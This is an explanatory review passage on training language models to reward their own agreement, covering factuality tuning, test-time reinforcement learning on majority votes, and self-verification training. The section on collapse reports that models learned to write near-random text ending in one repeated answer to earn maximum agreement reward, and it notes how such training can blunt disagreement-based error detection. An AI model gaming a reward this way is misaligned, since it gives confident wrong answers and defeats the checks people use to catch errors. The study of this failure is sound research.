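Taking a vote or running a series of checks takes extra computation for every question. Developers have tried to avoid this by rewarding a model during training for the answers its samples agree on, hoping that a single answer will then be as good as a vote. But the model gets the same reward whether the shared answer is true or false.

### Factuality tuning

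The best-known application to factual text is factuality tuning, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, tested on Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model writes several drafts for the same request, such as ten biographies of one person or six answers to a medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each draft into claims and turns each claim into a question.
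3. Llama 1 answers each question 20 times without seeing the draft, and software groups the matching answers.
4. A claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. A draft's score is the average over its claims.
5. For each pair of drafts, training makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. Ten drafts give 45 pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which minimizes

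L = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here w is the preferred draft and l is the other. π₀ and π are the probabilities the model gives to a draft before and after training, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred draft's probability grows by a larger factor than the other's.

The score doesn't depend on whether the sampled answers match the claim in the draft. If 14 of 20 answers give 1931 as the year a museum opened and 6 give 1934, the score is 0.7 whichever year the draft gave. Tian and colleagues also tried the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 here and doesn't depend on the draft's year either. The training therefore mostly encourages the model to mention facts that it recalls consistently, and an error repeated in every sampled answer gets the maximum score of 1.

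For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on a score based on reference texts, the share of a draft's claims that Wikipedia supports. They tested the models on 125 people and 100 medical conditions that weren't in the training data. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per response and the average share that were correct. The agreement rows use the largest-group score. The two "imitation only" models learned to imitate the drafts without being trained on preferences between them.

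| Model and training | Biographies, correct / wrong | Share correct | Medical answers, correct / wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, imitation only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 69.6% | 10.0 / 6.9 | 60.0% |
| Llama 1, agreement | 9.7 / 2.4 | 81.9% | 11.5 / 5.6 | 66.8% |
| Llama 1, Wikipedia | 14.5 / 3.7 | 81.2% | 12.6 / 4.2 | 74.6% |
| Llama 2, imitation only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
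| Llama 2, agreement | 11.7 / 3.5 | 78.3% | 12.9 / 5.3 | 70.6% |
| Llama 2, Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, unchanged | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, agreement | 19.1 / 5.0 | 79.5% | 12.6 / 7.2 | 62.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Wikipedia | 20.0 / 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 / 6.2 | 66.7% |

Training on agreement made the text more accurate. In Llama 1's biographies, it removed 63% of the wrong facts but also 28% of the correct ones. Training on the Wikipedia score removed fewer wrong facts there and slightly increased the number of correct ones. In the other comparisons, training on the Wikipedia score removed more wrong facts than training on agreement did. Agreement training probably penalizes true facts that the model recalls only some of the time, while a reference text can confirm them.

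The comparison somewhat favors the Wikipedia score, because the test also checked claims against Wikipedia. Even so, training on agreement improved Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, by only about two points on biographies and one on medical answers. The number of wrong facts in its medical answers also rose. Training it on Wikipedia scores from the other subject worked about as well, with 79.6% of facts correct on biographies and 63.5% on medical answers.

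According to the paper's abstract, factuality tuning cut the error rate by 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions, compared with Llama 2 Chat. Those figures are for tuning with the Wikipedia score, and the published shares of correct facts imply a 47% cut for biographies. In the paper's first version (Tian et al., 2023), which used smaller test sets, the cuts were 58% and 40%. On biographies, Llama 2 trained on its own agreement was only about one point more accurate than the chat model and stated little more than half as many correct facts.

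### Later training for factual accuracy

These models are long obsolete, and later methods mostly rely on other signals. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) found that preference training made Llama 3 8B's biographies more accurate, but nearly all the training algorithms did poorly on other kinds of factual questions. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) replaced fixed pairs of drafts with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces new answers throughout training and a program rewards the better ones. It warns that rewarding factual accuracy alone can have unintended results. One obvious risk is that the model learns to say very little.

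*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses that risk by rewarding responses for covering a checklist of facts and being truthful. The researchers prepare the checklist in advance from knowledge they have verified and the base model has, so training doesn't require a search for every claim. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) corrects preference pairs using labels that mark each response as factual or not. *FAITH* (2026) adds external knowledge to the training. It criticizes earlier factuality training, including the work by Tian and colleagues, for neglecting such knowledge and so leaving wrong answers uncorrected.

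### Majority vote as a reward

Training on agreement has become much more common in mathematics. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions themselves without using the answer key:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label.
3. Each response earns 1 point if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
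4. Training on 32 of the responses makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model.

This method takes the majority vote among a model's own answers, as self-consistency does, and then trains the model on the result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME contest and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on the science questions in GPQA fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Across the six models in the main comparison, the change on GPQA ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 percentage points.

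Some of the gain in mathematics may come from the model learning to finish its answers to problems it could already solve, rather than from better reasoning. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, but 32.5% of those at the second-hardest level. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

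Zuo and colleagues explain why training can work even when the vote is often wrong. On AIME, the initial vote produced the right label for Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, the winning answer is 5, and another sample's answer is 9. That sample gets no reward, just as it would with the right label. The researchers call this a "lucky hit". It happened often because the model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

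Lucky hits should be rarer when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, as it often does on factual questions. They can't occur when a question has only two possible answers, such as true and false, so a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

### How agreement rises without accuracy

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote over 15 samples picks the wrong answer 79% of the time. When it does, training rewards only the samples that gave the wrong answer, which makes that answer more common. If the right answer falls to 30%, the next vote is wrong 95% of the time.

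On another question, the model might start out answering correctly 60% of the time, and the same process will usually push that rate toward 100%. Average accuracy on the two questions is 50% both before and after training, but the share of samples that give the more common answer rises from 60% to nearly 100%.

As the Condorcet theorem predicts, drawing more samples makes this worse on the first question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly this happens. If the right answer has a probability of at most 1/2 − γ, a vote over m samples is wrong with a probability of at least

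1 − e^(−2mγ²).

With γ at 0.1 and 101 samples, this is 87%. The exact figure for a model that is right 40% of the time is about 98%. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found a similar effect in experiments. Drawing more samples per question made training converge faster and collapse earlier.

The example treats questions separately, but training on one question also changes the model's answers to others. This can improve accuracy or make training fail completely. In one of Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of a single answer after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the original model's majority vote.

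Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) continued such training for much longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 answers and compared it with a copy trained on the correct answers. On two of three sets of training problems, the two copies reached about the same peak accuracy. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems, they improved at a similar rate at first. After 400 to 600 training steps, the copy trained on votes began to lose accuracy, while the other kept improving.

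The drop coincided with a sudden jump in agreement. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because all the samples match. Training also collapsed on one of the easier sets after more than two passes through the problems.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding out 1% of the training problems was enough.
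- They took all the labels from votes by the original model and never updated them. Training was then stable, with about the same accuracy as the updated labels had given at their best.
- They trained only on the third of the problems where the original model agreed with itself most. This delayed the collapse and required no answer key.

Fixed labels stop the model from changing its target during training, but they don't correct votes that were wrong from the start. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reduces collapse by separating the reward from the model being trained. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used an answer key to exclude questions with wrong votes, which substantially reduced collapse. This suggests that wrong labels contribute to collapse, but anyone with a full answer key could train on the correct answers instead. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses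 an external tool to check the answers, so that a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

Results from November 2026 show that collapse is still common in small models. Wang and colleagues applied test-time reinforcement learning to five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On GPQA, accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. Their own method, which makes smaller updates when the vote is close, matched or beat the best competitor in 24 of 30 comparisons. The method addresses votes that go wrong by chance, but not those in which the model's usual answer is wrong.

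Other results are more favorable. *TTPO* (2026) combined majority-vote labels with a different training objective and beat one method that used correct answers, again on reasoning tasks. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still calls it an open question when training without labels works.

Training for agreement can also make disagreement less useful as a warning sign. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) trains models to minimize semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect errors. If such training makes a model repeat its errors, a check based on disagreement will miss more of them. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) instead trains models to vary their answers more. Afterward, the models were less likely to give nearly identical wrong answers, and semantic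 entropy detected errors better.

*Position* (August 2026) argues for training models to be consistent across related questions, such as those where one answer logically implies another. One of its proposals keeps the usual training objective and adds a consistency term. This combination would probably discourage a model from giving the same answer to everything, but a coherent set of false answers would still satisfy the consistency term.

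### Training a model to judge its own answers

Another approach is to reward a model for judging its answers correctly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with known answers. The model solves each problem eight times, and a program compares the solutions with the answer key. The model then sees a problem with one of its solutions and judges whether that solution is correct. It earns a reward only for a verdict that matches the key, never for solving a problem. Half of the solutions it judges are right and half are wrong, so accepting every solution would earn a reward only half the time.

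The table compares this with ordinary training, which rewards correct solutions. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Trained to solve | Tokens | Trained to judge | Tokens | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 | 40.3% |

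Models trained only to judge solutions got about as many problems right as models trained to solve problems, and their responses were shorter. They also became better at judging another model's solutions. The smallest model's judging accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve problems had almost no effect on that accuracy. For the largest model, the two kinds of training had nearly the same effect, raising judging accuracy from 64.5% to 69.5% and 68.8%.

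The training signal here comes from an answer key, so this isn't training on the model's own agreement. The researchers leave open whether the result holds outside mathematics or for larger models. The result may not carry over to factual questions, because finding mistakes in one calculation teaches steps that help solve the next, while learning to reject a wrong opening year for one museum doesn't reveal when another opened. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to verify a fact before they can produce it, but their models learned from sentences that stated the fact.

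No published study seems to show that training a model only to judge factual claims makes it give more correct answers. The nearest result is in *Do I Really Know?*, which trained eight small models on trivia questions with reference answers. In each training example, the model answers a question, answers a related one without seeing its first answer, and then answers the original question again. If its two answers to the original question conflict, it learns to decline. The training leaves wrong answers in the example as context but doesn't teach the model to produce them.

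The better of two trained versions of Gemma-2-9B answered 10.0% of all questions wrongly, down from 22.0% before training, and 74.7% correctly, down from 77.0%. Declining to answer whenever separate samples disagreed gave almost the same result for this model, with 11.3% wrong and 74.0% correct. For Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model gave more correct answers than this method did (61.1% against 54.9%) but also more wrong ones (10.5% against 6.9%). None of the eight models gave more correct answers after training than before.

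The researchers also discarded training examples in which the model's first answer was wrong and its second was consistent with it. The models therefore had no examples of declining when they were consistently wrong.
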